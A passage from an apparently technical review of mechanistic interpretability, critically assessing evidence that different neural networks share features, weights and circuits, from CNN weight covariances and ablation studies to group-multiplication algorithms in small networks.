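Researchers could measure how much comparing weights adds to comparing activations. In model B, they could use regression to predict the later feature's activations from those of the earlier features, which estimates the weights from activations alone. If the feature-level weights in model A predict those in model B no better than this estimate does, the weights match mostly because the activations match. If model A's weights are the better predictor, they provide further evidence that the two models build the feature in the same way.

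### Populations of weights in image networks

Another approach is to compare the weights of a whole layer as a population, without identifying any features. Guth and Ménard (2024) did this in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* for image classifiers based on VGG-11, which has eight convolutional layers.

They first align the layer below. If $\phi(x)$ and $\phi'(x)$ are the activations of that layer in two networks, they find the rotation $A$ that minimises the average of $\lVert A\phi(x)-\phi'(x)\rVert^2$. A neuron in the next layer of the first network, with weights $w$, computes the same thing as one in the next layer of the second, with weights $w'$, if $w\cdot\phi(x)\approx w'\cdot\phi'(x)$. Since $\phi'(x)\approx A\phi(x)$, this requires $w'\approx Aw$ rather than $w'\approx w$.

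Guth and Ménard compute the covariance of the weights across all the neurons in a layer of each network, instead of looking for such pairs of neurons, and compare the two covariances after alignment. The leading eigenvectors of each covariance are the directions in the previous layer that the neurons collectively weight most.

Before doing this, they separated the spatial and channel parts of the weights, which a convolutional layer normally combines. The spatial part determines which positions in a small patch affect a neuron, and the channel part determines which earlier neurons it takes input from. From the second layer onwards, the spatial parts had nearly the same eigenvectors across layers, filter sizes and datasets, and even in a network trained on random labels. They therefore fixed the spatial part in advance and trained only the channel part, which reduced accuracy only slightly.

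They scored the similarity of two channel covariances with a measure that equals 1 when the covariances have the same shape, then rescaled it so that a floor becomes 0 and a ceiling becomes 1. The floor is the similarity between the first covariance and a randomly rotated copy of it. The ceiling is the similarity between the first covariance and an estimate of it from a new random sample of as many neurons as the layer has. Few of the whole-layer comparisons of activations had both a floor and a ceiling.

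Two networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds had very similar channel covariances. Networks trained on different datasets, including two disjoint sets of 100 ImageNet classes, were also similar over a range of layers, but the similarity decreased towards the output. Two networks trained on different random labels were similar up to the fifth layer. But a network trained on random labels scored only about 0.2 against one trained on the true labels. All these networks had the same architecture and were trained on small natural images, so the shared architecture and type of image alone can't explain the high scores among the networks trained on true labels.

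This is good evidence that something about the weights is reproducible, but not that the features match. Suppose one layer has separate neurons for fur and wheels, while another has neurons for their scaled sum and difference, as in the CKA example. The weights have the same covariance in both layers, but after the ReLU the neurons compute different things. Guth and colleagues generated new networks by drawing each neuron's weights at random, using the covariances of a trained network with fixed spatial filters. With enough neurons per layer, the new networks were about as accurate on CIFAR-10 as the original, although their individual neurons were different.

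The objection from matched activations applies here as well. Guth and colleagues could approximate the leading eigenvectors of a layer's weights quite well from the covariance of its input activations, so layers mostly read the directions in which their inputs vary most. We should therefore expect two networks with similar activations to have somewhat similar weights. Guth and Ménard also don't try to interpret the individual channel eigenvectors.

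### The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the much broader claim that networks with the same architecture tend to converge on the same low-dimensional subspace of weights in each layer, largely regardless of their initialisation and training data. To find the subspace, they stack the weights of many models, subtract the mean, and use principal component analysis or a similar method to find the few directions that account for most of the variation. They can then describe each model by a short list of coefficients, one for each direction.

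Kaushik and colleagues found a 16-dimensional subspace from the weights of about 500 Vision Transformers (image models built like language models) from the public repository Hugging Face. When they replaced the weights of five further models with the nearest point in that subspace, average accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 87.8%. They got similar results with adapters, or LoRAs, for the language model Mistral-7B. An adapter is a small set of trained changes to a model whose own weights stay fixed. On nine tasks whose adapters were left out when finding the subspace, adapters rebuilt from it scored 72.3, compared with 73.7 for the originals. The score was 55.8 when the subspace was found from 50 adapters instead of 450.

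As evidence of universality, this depends on whether the models are independent, and most of them probably aren't:

| Collection | Models | Origin of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B adapters | 500 | One base model |
| Vision Transformers | about 500 | Probably one base model for many |
| Stable Diffusion XL adapters | about 300 | One base model |
| GPT-2 | 177 | Unclear |
| Llama-3-8B | 50 | Fine-tuned from one base model |
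| StyleGAN2 | 20 | Some from scratch, a few fine-tuned |
| Geometry Distributions (3D shapes) | 20 | All from scratch |
| ResNet-50 | 9 | All from scratch |
| Flan-T5 | 8 | Fine-tuned from one base model |

At least 858 of these roughly 1,580 models (about 54%) share a base with the rest of their collection. Kaushik and colleagues describe the Vision Transformers as having varied initialisations, but many of their names begin with "vit-base-patch16-224", the name of a popular pretrained model, which suggests but doesn't prove that they share a base. If all the Vision Transformers do, the proportion rises to about 86%.

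Models fine-tuned from a common base inherit the same neurons in the same order, so their neurons don't need to be matched before their weights are compared. Fine-tuning also usually changes the weights only a little. The changes lie in a small subspace, which could save a lot of storage, but this finding comes from adapting one network to many tasks, so it provides little evidence about whether separately trained networks converge.

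An adapter stores its changes to the weights as a product $BA$ of two thin matrices, but for any invertible matrix $R$, the pair $BR$ and $R^{-1}A$ gives the same product. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that their subspace describes the stored matrices rather than the changes themselves, and that analyzing the product would avoid this problem.

The nine ResNet-50 models are a better test of convergence because they started from separate random weights and trained on largely different datasets, including faces, radiology images and house numbers. On five of the datasets, models rebuilt from a subspace computed without using them had an average accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 81.0% for the originals. But the shared subspace covers only the spatial part of the weights. For a 3×3 filter, it describes the pattern of nine numbers in each grid, while each model keeps its own coefficients for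 every pair of channels. Most of the convolutional layers in a ResNet-50 have 1×1 filters, which have no spatial pattern to share. The result therefore agrees with Guth and Ménard's finding about spatial filters, but does not show whether the networks connect the same features to one another.

A stronger test would use models trained from different seeds. Researchers would align neurons across the models by their activations, find a subspace for the full weight matrices of some models, and measure how well it reconstructs the weights of the others. They would then repeat this with each model's neurons in a random order. If the reconstruction were just as good, the subspace would reflect general properties of weight matrices and not any correspondence between neurons.

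Even passing this test would not show that the models share a circuit. A subspace that contains the weight matrix $W$ also contains $-W$, so fur could excite the dog feature in one model and inhibit it in another while both models lay in the same one-dimensional subspace. The circuit depends on the coefficients, which Kaushik and colleagues allow to vary. They can adapt a Vision Transformer to a new task by training only about 10,000 coefficients within a fixed subspace, which is useful because one subspace can contain many different computations. They also list the limited interpretability of the subspace's directions as an open problem. To determine whether two models in the subspace share a circuit, a researcher would still have to identify features in each model and compare the weights that connect those features.

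## Interventions on circuits in trained models

Matching weights show that two networks connect their features in the same way, but not that either network relies on those connections. An intervention tests this by changing one part of a running network and measuring how the output changes.

### What ablation and patching add

Suppose an attention head is active whenever a model gets a task right. The head may be producing the answer, or it may only be reading an answer that earlier layers produced. Ablation can often distinguish these cases, because removing a head that only reads the answer shouldn't make the model much worse at the task.

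The result of ablating an attention head depends on what replaces its output. Zero is the simplest choice, but if the output is normally around 3, later layers receive a value that was rare in training, and this alone can lower performance. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output, and resample ablation substitutes its output on another input. Removing random heads also lowers performance somewhat, so researchers should compare any drop with the drop from removing the same number of random heads in the same layers.

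Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the model on a clean input and on a corrupted version with a different correct answer, then copies one component's activation from one run into the other. For example, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In the corrupted version, Mary gives the book, so the answer is "John". If copying one attention head's clean activation into the corrupted run changes the answer back to "Mary", the head carries information about who gave the book. Both sentences have the same topic and length, so neither can explain the effect. Similarly, a researcher could patch activations between photographs of a dog before and after its fur is shaved. The effect should be much larger if the component detects fur than if it detects dog bodies.

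The direction of patching matters when a model has two routes to an answer:

| | Corrupt one route in the clean run | Restore one route in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either route is enough | Answer stays right | Answer becomes right |
| The model needs both routes | Answer becomes wrong | Answer stays wrong |

If either of two routes is enough, ablating them one at a time would make both look unimportant. Real models have such backups. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which other heads contributed more after researchers ablated the important ones.

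### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known example of a component that researchers have both found in many language models and tested by ablation. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 Transformers and performed more than 50,000 head ablations. They defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's score as the next prediction. Random tokens have no topic or grammar, so a head that merely favours plausible continuations wouldn't qualify.

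The behavioural definition of an induction head was chosen partly because weights are much harder to analyse in large models with feed-forward layers. Finding induction heads in two models therefore shows that both contain heads with the same function, but not that their weights implement it in the same way.

In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The models also became much better at using context in the same period. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position ($e^{0.4}\approx1.5$).

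The timing is only a correlation. As they acknowledge, models might learn at that point to combine information across layers, which would make both induction heads and other uses of context possible. They therefore tried changing the architecture. An induction head normally depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. They removed this requirement by mixing each token's key, the vector that heads use to find it, with the key of the token before:

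$$k_j'=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. One-layer models, which had never become good at using context, now did so, and deeper models did so earlier than before.

Ablation gave the strongest evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all the benefit of context seemed to come from induction heads. But Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their largest models, so the evidence there that induction heads account for most of the benefit is mainly correlational.

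Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, in the weights of Pythia models, heads that behaved like induction heads were connected more strongly to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers were. Few other results show the same relation between the same two kinds of component in the weights of several models. However, this result covers only one measure of connection strength, and the models share their training data and basic design.

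Researchers have found other recurring heads. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists successor heads, which continue sequences such as days of the week, but describes the overall evidence for universal circuits as mixed.

### Moving activations between models

Model stitching connects the early layers of model A to the later layers of model B, whereas ablation and ordinary patching work within one model. Let $h_A$ be the output of A's early layers. The researcher freezes both models and trains a map $T$ so that B's later layers produce the same outputs as A when given $T(h_A)$ instead of their usual input.

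Stitching can succeed even if the models share no features. Suppose A's early layers correctly classify each picture as a dog or a car and represent this as $a=+1$ or $a=-1$. B's later layers compute legs + fur − 2 × wheels and output "dog" if the result is positive. The map $T(a)=(a,\,a,\,-a)$ gives every dog the values legs 1, fur 1 and wheels −1, for a total of 4. Every car gets the opposite values, for a total of −4. The stitched model makes no mistakes, although the layer of A that supplies the activations has no feature for legs, fur or wheels. For dogs, B also receives a wheels value of −1, which no real picture would produce.

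Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, found something similar in recurrent networks, which carry a state from one token to the next. The networks read between 1 and 20 tokens and then had to produce the same number of response tokens. Stitching two networks together worked almost perfectly even when the map passed on only two dimensions of a 128-dimensional state. Grant explains that the map can use any information in the source network, including information that the source doesn't use, and that it needs to find only one adequate state of the target for each behaviour. Grant also cites earlier work that successfully stitched together networks trained on quite different tasks.

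Model Alignment Search is a stricter test because it exchanges only part of the state. It extends Distributed Alignment Search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) that looks for the parts of one network that correspond to the variables of a simple algorithm, such as a running count. Grant's version learns a rotation for each model, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, along with a scale. The aim is for the first few coordinates of the rotated states to hold the same variable in both models. For two models of equal width, the exchange is

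$$h_B'=Q_B^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q_B h_B+D\,Q_A h_A\big],$$

where $D$ keeps only those first coordinates. Suppose B's rotated state is (7, 0.3) and A's is (4, −2), and the first coordinate is the count. The exchange gives B the state (4, 0.3), so B should now produce four responses instead of seven. Training includes exchanges in both directions and between different inputs to the same model, which encourages the rotations to keep irrelevant information out of the exchanged part.

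Two recurrent networks trained from different seeds could exchange their counts using as few as four dimensions. Exchanges between recurrent networks and small Transformers mostly failed, although their hidden states looked fairly similar by CKA and another whole-layer score. Grant attributes the failures to the Transformer recomputing the count from the tokens at every step, so replacing its hidden state at one step has no lasting effect. These failures show that the two architectures use their hidden states differently, not that the Transformer lacks a count.

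Grant also compared recurrent networks trained on different number tasks, such as producing the count modulo 4 or rounded to a multiple of three. Exchanging the number variable worked well within each network but less well between networks trained on different tasks. A probe that tested only whether each network contained the number would probably have missed this difference.

The rotations are still fitted to behaviour, so a successful exchange shows that two models hold a variable in interchangeable forms, but not which features or weights produce it. A useful control would scramble the counts, so that a 4 from A should make B respond nine times, a 5 should make it respond twice, and so on. If the method could learn this arbitrary code almost as well as the real one, its success on the real one would mean little. Rotations preserve distances, so they should do worse on the scrambled code,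 while a flexible enough stitching map could learn both.

### The same behaviour from different parts

Models with the same ability can use different circuits. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* tests whether models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters share a circuit for comparing numbers. The Qwen models had very similar circuits, in which a few attention heads write the relevant information. In models from other families, that information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. The agreement within the Qwen family is weaker evidence of universality than agreement between families would be, because one developer's models usually share much of their training data and design.

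*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared three models with about a billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary Transformers trained on different data. OLMoE 1B-7B has 64 small expert networks in each feed-forward layer and uses eight per token. One of the four tasks was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. Researchers had earlier described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. It includes name-mover heads, which attend to the correct name, and S-inhibition heads, which attend to the repeated name and suppress it.

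Xu looked for heads with these attention patterns in each model, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Top five name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Top five S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

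As a control, Xu ablated ten random sets of heads from the same layers as the selected ones. For OLMoE's name movers, the random sets lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points on average, so the 18-point drop from ablating the selected heads is specific to those heads. For OLMo's name movers, the random sets lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, so the 17-point drop is much weaker evidence of an effect specific to those heads.

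A head's attention pattern isn't enough to show that the head helps produce the answer. In Pythia, the strongest name mover attended to the correct name about 20 times as much as to the repeated name, but ablating the top five name movers improved accuracy by seven points. Xu calls such heads correlates and suggests that they read an answer that earlier layers have already computed.

That may be only part of the explanation, though. Ablating the S-inhibition heads alone lowered Pythia's accuracy by 33 points, but ablating them together with the name movers lowered it by 53 and made the model score the wrong name above the correct one. The name movers could therefore be a backup that matters only when the S-inhibition heads are ablated. Ablating random sets of heads as large as the combined set would show how much of the extra drop comes just from removing more heads.

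In another task, the model had to recall which of two people lived in which city. Ablating the five Pythia heads that seemed most relevant raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, so these heads had been interfering with the task. Four of the five attended mainly to the start of the text.

Measuring only accuracy can also hide an ablation's effect. When OLMo had to complete a range of years with a later year, ablating the five most relevant heads lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, but the average score advantage of valid over invalid years fell from 5 to about 3.

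Xu's results are good evidence that the models rely on different heads to different degrees, but they don't show that the models have nothing in common. Xu concludes that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model had the same main kind of head with a similar effect, which is too strong. In the task about cities, previous-token heads were the main kind in both OLMo and OLMoE, with drops of 32 and 38 points. In the task about names, S-inhibition heads had almost the same effect in Pythia and OLMo, though they were the main kind only in OLMo.

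Each model also comes from a single training run. Xu acknowledges that the main kind of head might change with the seed, in which case some of the differences between these models would not be due to their data or architecture.

### Different-looking circuits with one mechanism

The opposite error is to conclude that two circuits work differently because their parts differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this inference within single models. They gave the model five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. They used five Pythia models and five conditions, four with words from a single band of frequency in the training data and one that mixed the bands. Three samples of words per condition gave 75 circuits across the five models.

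They found the circuits with ACDC, an automatic method that starts with all the connections between heads and feed-forward layers. It corrupts the connections one at a time and removes those that hardly change the model's predictions. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either.

In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different frequency bands had an overlap of only 0.37. Circuits from different samples of the same band had an overlap of only 0.39, so most of the variation came from repeating the search. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

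They then tested whether connections found in only one band help only with words from that band. They started with a core of connections common to all five conditions, added the connections specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other bands divided by the gain on the band where they found the connections. In the largest model, accuracy rose by an average of 73.3 percentage points on the other bands and 75.6 on the original band, an efficiency of about 97%. Across the five models, efficiency ranged from 81% to 97%. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by at most three points.

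These percentages show that supposedly specialised connections in one model are useful for other words too, but they do not measure transfer between models. They also depend on the type of ablation. The efficiency for the largest model fell to 66% when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of activations from corrupted inputs.

Other tests support the same conclusion, at least for the four larger models. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to close at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit. The researchers also replaced activations for a sequence of rare words with those for a sequence of common words, and vice versa. In at least 94% of cases, the model then gave the answer for the sequence that the inserted activations came from.

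Such tests might show any two circuits to be equivalent, even when they differ. To check for this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small Transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the equivalence test correctly detected differences in both structure and function.

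Researchers who compare circuits between models therefore need the agreement between searches within each model as a ceiling, as they do for dictionaries. If two searches in one model share only 39% of their connections, a similar overlap between two models is no evidence that the models work differently.

High overlap can also be misleading. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 1,000 examples, they scored every attention head and feed-forward block with an approximation to activation patching and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The circuit for a task consisted of the components kept for at least half the examples. These components typically made up 89% of a single example's circuit, which suggests that the method finds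 something stable.

The first scoring method found much the same circuit for every task. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more, on average, than ablating the circuits for other tasks. With a second scoring method, the gap was 5.4 points. Much of the overlap between tasks came from feed-forward blocks, which made up over 90% of the Gemma circuits under the first method. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of task. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

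Circuits made of individual neurons had the opposite problem. Ablating them reduced performance on their own task far more than on other tasks, but typically only 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit also appeared in the circuits for at least half the examples.

Li and Subramani made these comparisons within each model, but their work suggests an important control for comparing different models. If two models have similar addition circuits, researchers should check whether one model's addition circuit resembles the other's logic circuit just as closely. If it does, the match shows only that both models need their feed-forward blocks.

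### Predicting one model's circuit from another's

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, ask whether a small model's circuit can predict a larger model's. They give each head and feed-forward block in the small model a score for its importance to a task. A learned matrix $W$ turns this list of scores, $s$, into a list for the large model:

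$$m=\sigma(sW).$$

Each entry of $m$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of a component's activation comes from the clean input, with the rest coming from a corrupted one. Training adjusts $W$ to bring the large model's predictions close to its normal ones, and a penalty on the average of $m$ keeps the circuit small. This avoids searching for a circuit in the large model, but it uses that model's behaviour.

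Their best results were for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The scores below measure how well the circuit preserves the large model's performance, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Random choices of $W$ scored 0.25 on every task.

| Task | Circuit found directly in the 3B model | Predicted from the 1B model | Predicted from scrambled 1B scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names (as in Xu's study) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
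| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| ARC Challenge (harder questions) | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

For each prediction from the 1B model, Shao and colleagues trained $W$ on the other five tasks. The training data for addition therefore included subtraction, and the training data for the hard science questions included the easy ones. Only multiple choice and names have no similar task among the other five. The prediction was much better than the one from scrambled scores for multiple choice, but only slightly better for names. On arithmetic, the direct method did no better than chance, so the large improvements over it are less impressive than they seem.

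Li and Subramani's results suggest another explanation for the successes. If circuits for different tasks mostly contain the same components, $W$ could learn one general-purpose circuit for the large model and produce it for almost any task. The scrambled scores only partly test this, since they don't look like the scores for any real task. A better test would be to give $W$ the small model's scores for addition and test the resulting circuit on multiple choice. If that circuit worked as well as the one produced from the multiple-choice scores, $W$ would not be translating task-specific circuits.

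The Llama models may also be related. Zhu and colleagues found that the 3-billion-parameter model derives from a larger one. If the 1-billion-parameter model derives from the same larger model, the two models' circuits could be similar because of their shared origin. Predictions were substantially worse for Qwen-2.5 models and for larger differences in size.

### Universal Circuits

Most of these studies describe circuits in terms of heads and feed-forward blocks, each of which can contain many features. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, by Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, presents Universal Circuits, a method that compares circuits of learned features in two vision models.

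Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate a computation instead of reconstructing activations. A transcoder reads the input to a feed-forward layer, turns it into a few active latents, and uses them to predict the layer's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. Researchers can then follow the connections from early latents to later ones and on to the final classification. Thasarathan and colleagues extended this to two models, with a single set of latents covering several layers of both. The training losses penalize dense latents and inaccurate outputs.

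They then pruned the latents to find a circuit for each class, such as "rabbit", in each model. For each pair of models, a few hundred shared latents typically appeared in both models' circuits. This common core retained 89–98% of the full circuit's classification accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other shared latents appeared in only one model's circuit, which Thasarathan and colleagues take to mean that the models weight the same concepts differently.

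Finally, they transferred a class from one model to the other without training the second model further. This is a demanding test of the shared latents, because the first model's way of recognising the class has to work with the second model's features.

As with crosscoders, part of the sharing comes from the joint training, so a large number of shared latents is not surprising. But the training doesn't force both models to use the same latents for a particular class, since some latents appear in only one model's circuit. The latents common to both circuits are therefore better evidence that the models learned the same features than the shared dictionary is.

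Whether the core of latents shared by both models' circuits is surprisingly large depends on how much overlap we would expect by chance. Suppose the dictionary has 20,000 latents and each model's circuit for rabbits contains 600. Two random selections of 600 would share about $600^2/20{,}000=18$ latents, so a core of 300 would be far larger than expected by chance. But both circuits have to come from latents that respond to pictures of rabbits. If only 1,000 latents do, two random selections from those would share about $600^2/1{,}000=360$, and a core of 300 would be no better than chance.

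A shared latent could also merge two different features, such as rabbits' fur in one model and their long ears in the other. Both circuits would depend on this latent, and the core would classify ordinary photographs well in both models. Even the class transfer could succeed if tested only on ordinary photographs. Pictures of furry animals with short ears and hairless animals with long ears would be more informative.

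Leaving all pictures of rabbits out of the transcoder's training data, and then looking for the rabbit circuits, would reduce the influence of joint training. Training could still merge fur and ears if they occur together in other animals, but not because of rabbits. If the common core still appeared and the class transfer still worked, they would be harder to attribute to joint training.

The most direct test would use the weights. Each model has its own directions for the shared latents, so researchers could compute the feature-level weights between early and later latents separately in each model, then apply the earlier test with shuffled labels. This would extend the comparison over several layers, as *Zoom In* requires. It would also distinguish models that use the same connections from models that merely reach the same classification with the same latents.

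## Small networks whose algorithm can be worked out in full

For certain mathematical tasks, researchers can run a small trained network on every possible input and list in advance every feature it might contain, neither of which is possible for a language model. They can therefore check a proposed algorithm against everything the small network does.

One such task is modular addition. The network receives two numbers from 0 to $n-1$ and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by $n$. When $n=12$, this is clock arithmetic, where 10 + 3 gives 1. When $n=59$, there are only $59^2=3{,}481$ possible inputs. Another task is group composition. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, where every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers from 0 to $n-1$ form a group under modular addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group,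 called $S_5$, where combining two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other.

For $S_5$, *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains the network on a random 40% of the 14,400 pairs and tests it on the other 8,640. Memorising the training pairs doesn't help with the test pairs, because each is a new combination of elements that appear in the training pairs. Networks often memorise the training pairs first and only much later, quite suddenly, start to get the others right, which researchers call grokking.

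The possible features form a finite list because any function of a number modulo $n$ is a constant plus a sum of waves that complete a whole number of cycles between 0 and $n$. Modulo 5, the only distinct frequencies are 1 and 2, since a cosine of frequency 3 takes the same values at whole numbers as one of frequency 2. Researchers can therefore measure exactly how much of each frequency a neuron uses. Other finite groups have similar lists.

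### Uncorrelated features in the same algorithm

Suppose two networks add modulo 5 and are given $a=2$ and $b=4$, so the correct answer is 1. The first network uses frequency 1 and gives each possible answer $c$ the score $2\cos(2\pi(a+b-c)/5)$, while the second uses frequency 2 and gives it the score $2\cos(4\pi(a+b-c)/5)$.

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with frequency 1 | 0.62 | 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 | −1.62 |
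| Score with frequency 2 | −1.62 | 2 | −1.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum of the two | −1 | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both networks choose 1, and they agree on every other question too. But their input features, $\cos(2\pi a/5)$ and $\cos(4\pi a/5)$, are uncorrelated:

| Input $a$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\cos(2\pi a/5)$ | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| $\cos(4\pi a/5)$ | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
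| Product | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Each feature averages zero and their products sum to zero, so their correlation is exactly zero. The corresponding sines are also uncorrelated, so linear CKA on these features would be zero. Even the scores are uncorrelated over all combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$.

Yet both networks turn $a$ and $b$ into angles, add the angles and pick the answer whose angle matches the sum. They differ only in the size of each step around the circle, which is 72 degrees in one and 144 degrees in the other. Correlation can therefore miss a shared algorithm. It can also suggest a shared feature when one network detects fur and the other detects dogs.

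If we relabel every number as its double modulo 5, so that 1 becomes 2 and 3 becomes 1, the first network's features turn into the second's. Addition still works, because doubling $a+b$ gives the same result as adding the doubles of $a$ and $b$. Only four of the 120 relabellings of five numbers preserve addition, so allowing these four doesn't make every pair of networks match.

The last row of the first table suggests why a network would use several frequencies. The right answer leads the next-best by 1.38 with frequency 1 alone and by 5 with both frequencies.

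### Matrices for rearranging objects

An earlier study of a network trained on addition modulo 113 had found an algorithm of this kind. Chughtai and colleagues generalised it to all finite groups with the help of representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices mirrors combining the elements. (This is a different use of the word from a network's representation of its inputs.) Their proposed algorithm has three steps:

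1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$.
3. Give each answer $c$ the score $\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})\big)$, where $c^{-1}$ is the inverse of $c$ and the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

This score is called a character. It is highest when $c=ab$, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition the matrices are rotations in the plane, and the trace of a rotation by an angle $\theta$ is $2\cos\theta$, which gives the scores in the example.

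Every finite group has a limited number of irreducible representations, meaning ones that cannot be split into smaller representations. $S_5$ has seven, including a trivial one that is useless for the task. The simplest useful one, the sign representation, records whether a rearrangement consists of an even or odd number of swaps. The "standard" representation uses 4×4 matrices.

Chughtai and colleagues gave four lines of evidence that a network with 128 hidden neurons used this algorithm on $S_5$. First, a mixture of the sign and standard characters explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and using these two characters alone in place of the full scores reduced the test loss by 70%. Second, the weights that encode the inputs could have used up to 120 dimensions but used only 17, one for the sign representation and 16 for the entries of the standard matrices.

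The researchers found further evidence in the hidden neurons, of which seven responded only to the sign representation, 119 only to the standard one, and two never fired. They could also recover the matrices $\rho(ab)$ from the activations. Terms in $\rho(ab)$ explained only 11% of the variance of the standard neurons, but ablating those for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the roughly 4.8 expected from random guessing. Ablating the much larger terms in $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ made no difference.

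They repeated the analysis on seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds for each combination, and concluded that every network used the same algorithm. But the networks learned different representations. Over 50 seeds on $S_5$, the most common outcome was two representations, typically sign and standard, but some networks learned others or more than two. None learned the one with 6×6 matrices. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the simpler networks. Networks did not always learn the representations with the smallest matrices. The study therefore supports weak but not strong universality, because even a change of seed could change the features.

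### A different explanation of the same networks

Other researchers soon argued that the common principle in that conclusion was wrong. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks in the same way on $S_5$ and on $S_6$, the rearrangements of six objects. They found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied the matrices, except those of the sign representation, which are single numbers. They argued that the networks instead sort the rearrangements into cosets.

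A coset in this case might be all the rearrangements that move the object in position 5 to position 1. Suppose five cards in a row are rearranged twice. Let $q$ be the position to which the first rearrangement moves the card in position 5, and let $r$ be the position from which the second rearrangement moves a card to position 1. The card that started in position 5 ends in position 1 exactly when $q=r$.

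One neuron can check this by giving the positions 1 to 5 the values $t=(4,2,0,-2,-4)$ and computing

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t_r-t_q).$$

If $q=r$, the result is 0. If $q=4$ and $r=2$, it is $2-(-2)=4$, so the neuron fires and the card can't be in position 1. But if $q=2$ and $r=4$, the difference is −4 and the ReLU turns it into 0, although the card isn't in position 1 here either. A second neuron with the signs reversed detects these cases. A network with neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and final position has enough information to identify the whole rearrangement.

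Stander and colleagues tested every neuron in 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on $S_6$ against every subgroup, the smaller groups from which cosets are built. For more than 99% of the neurons, sorting the inputs into the cosets of some subgroup explained part of the neuron's variance, and usually almost all of it. Removing the neurons that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks.

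They also intervened on those networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution to the neurons reduced accuracy to zero, whereas reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if the two contributions have to cancel. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value lowered the average loss, although the networks had never trained with it. The matrix account doesn't predict the lower loss, but the coset account explains it, since a single neuron can detect a mismatch in either direction with the absolute value.

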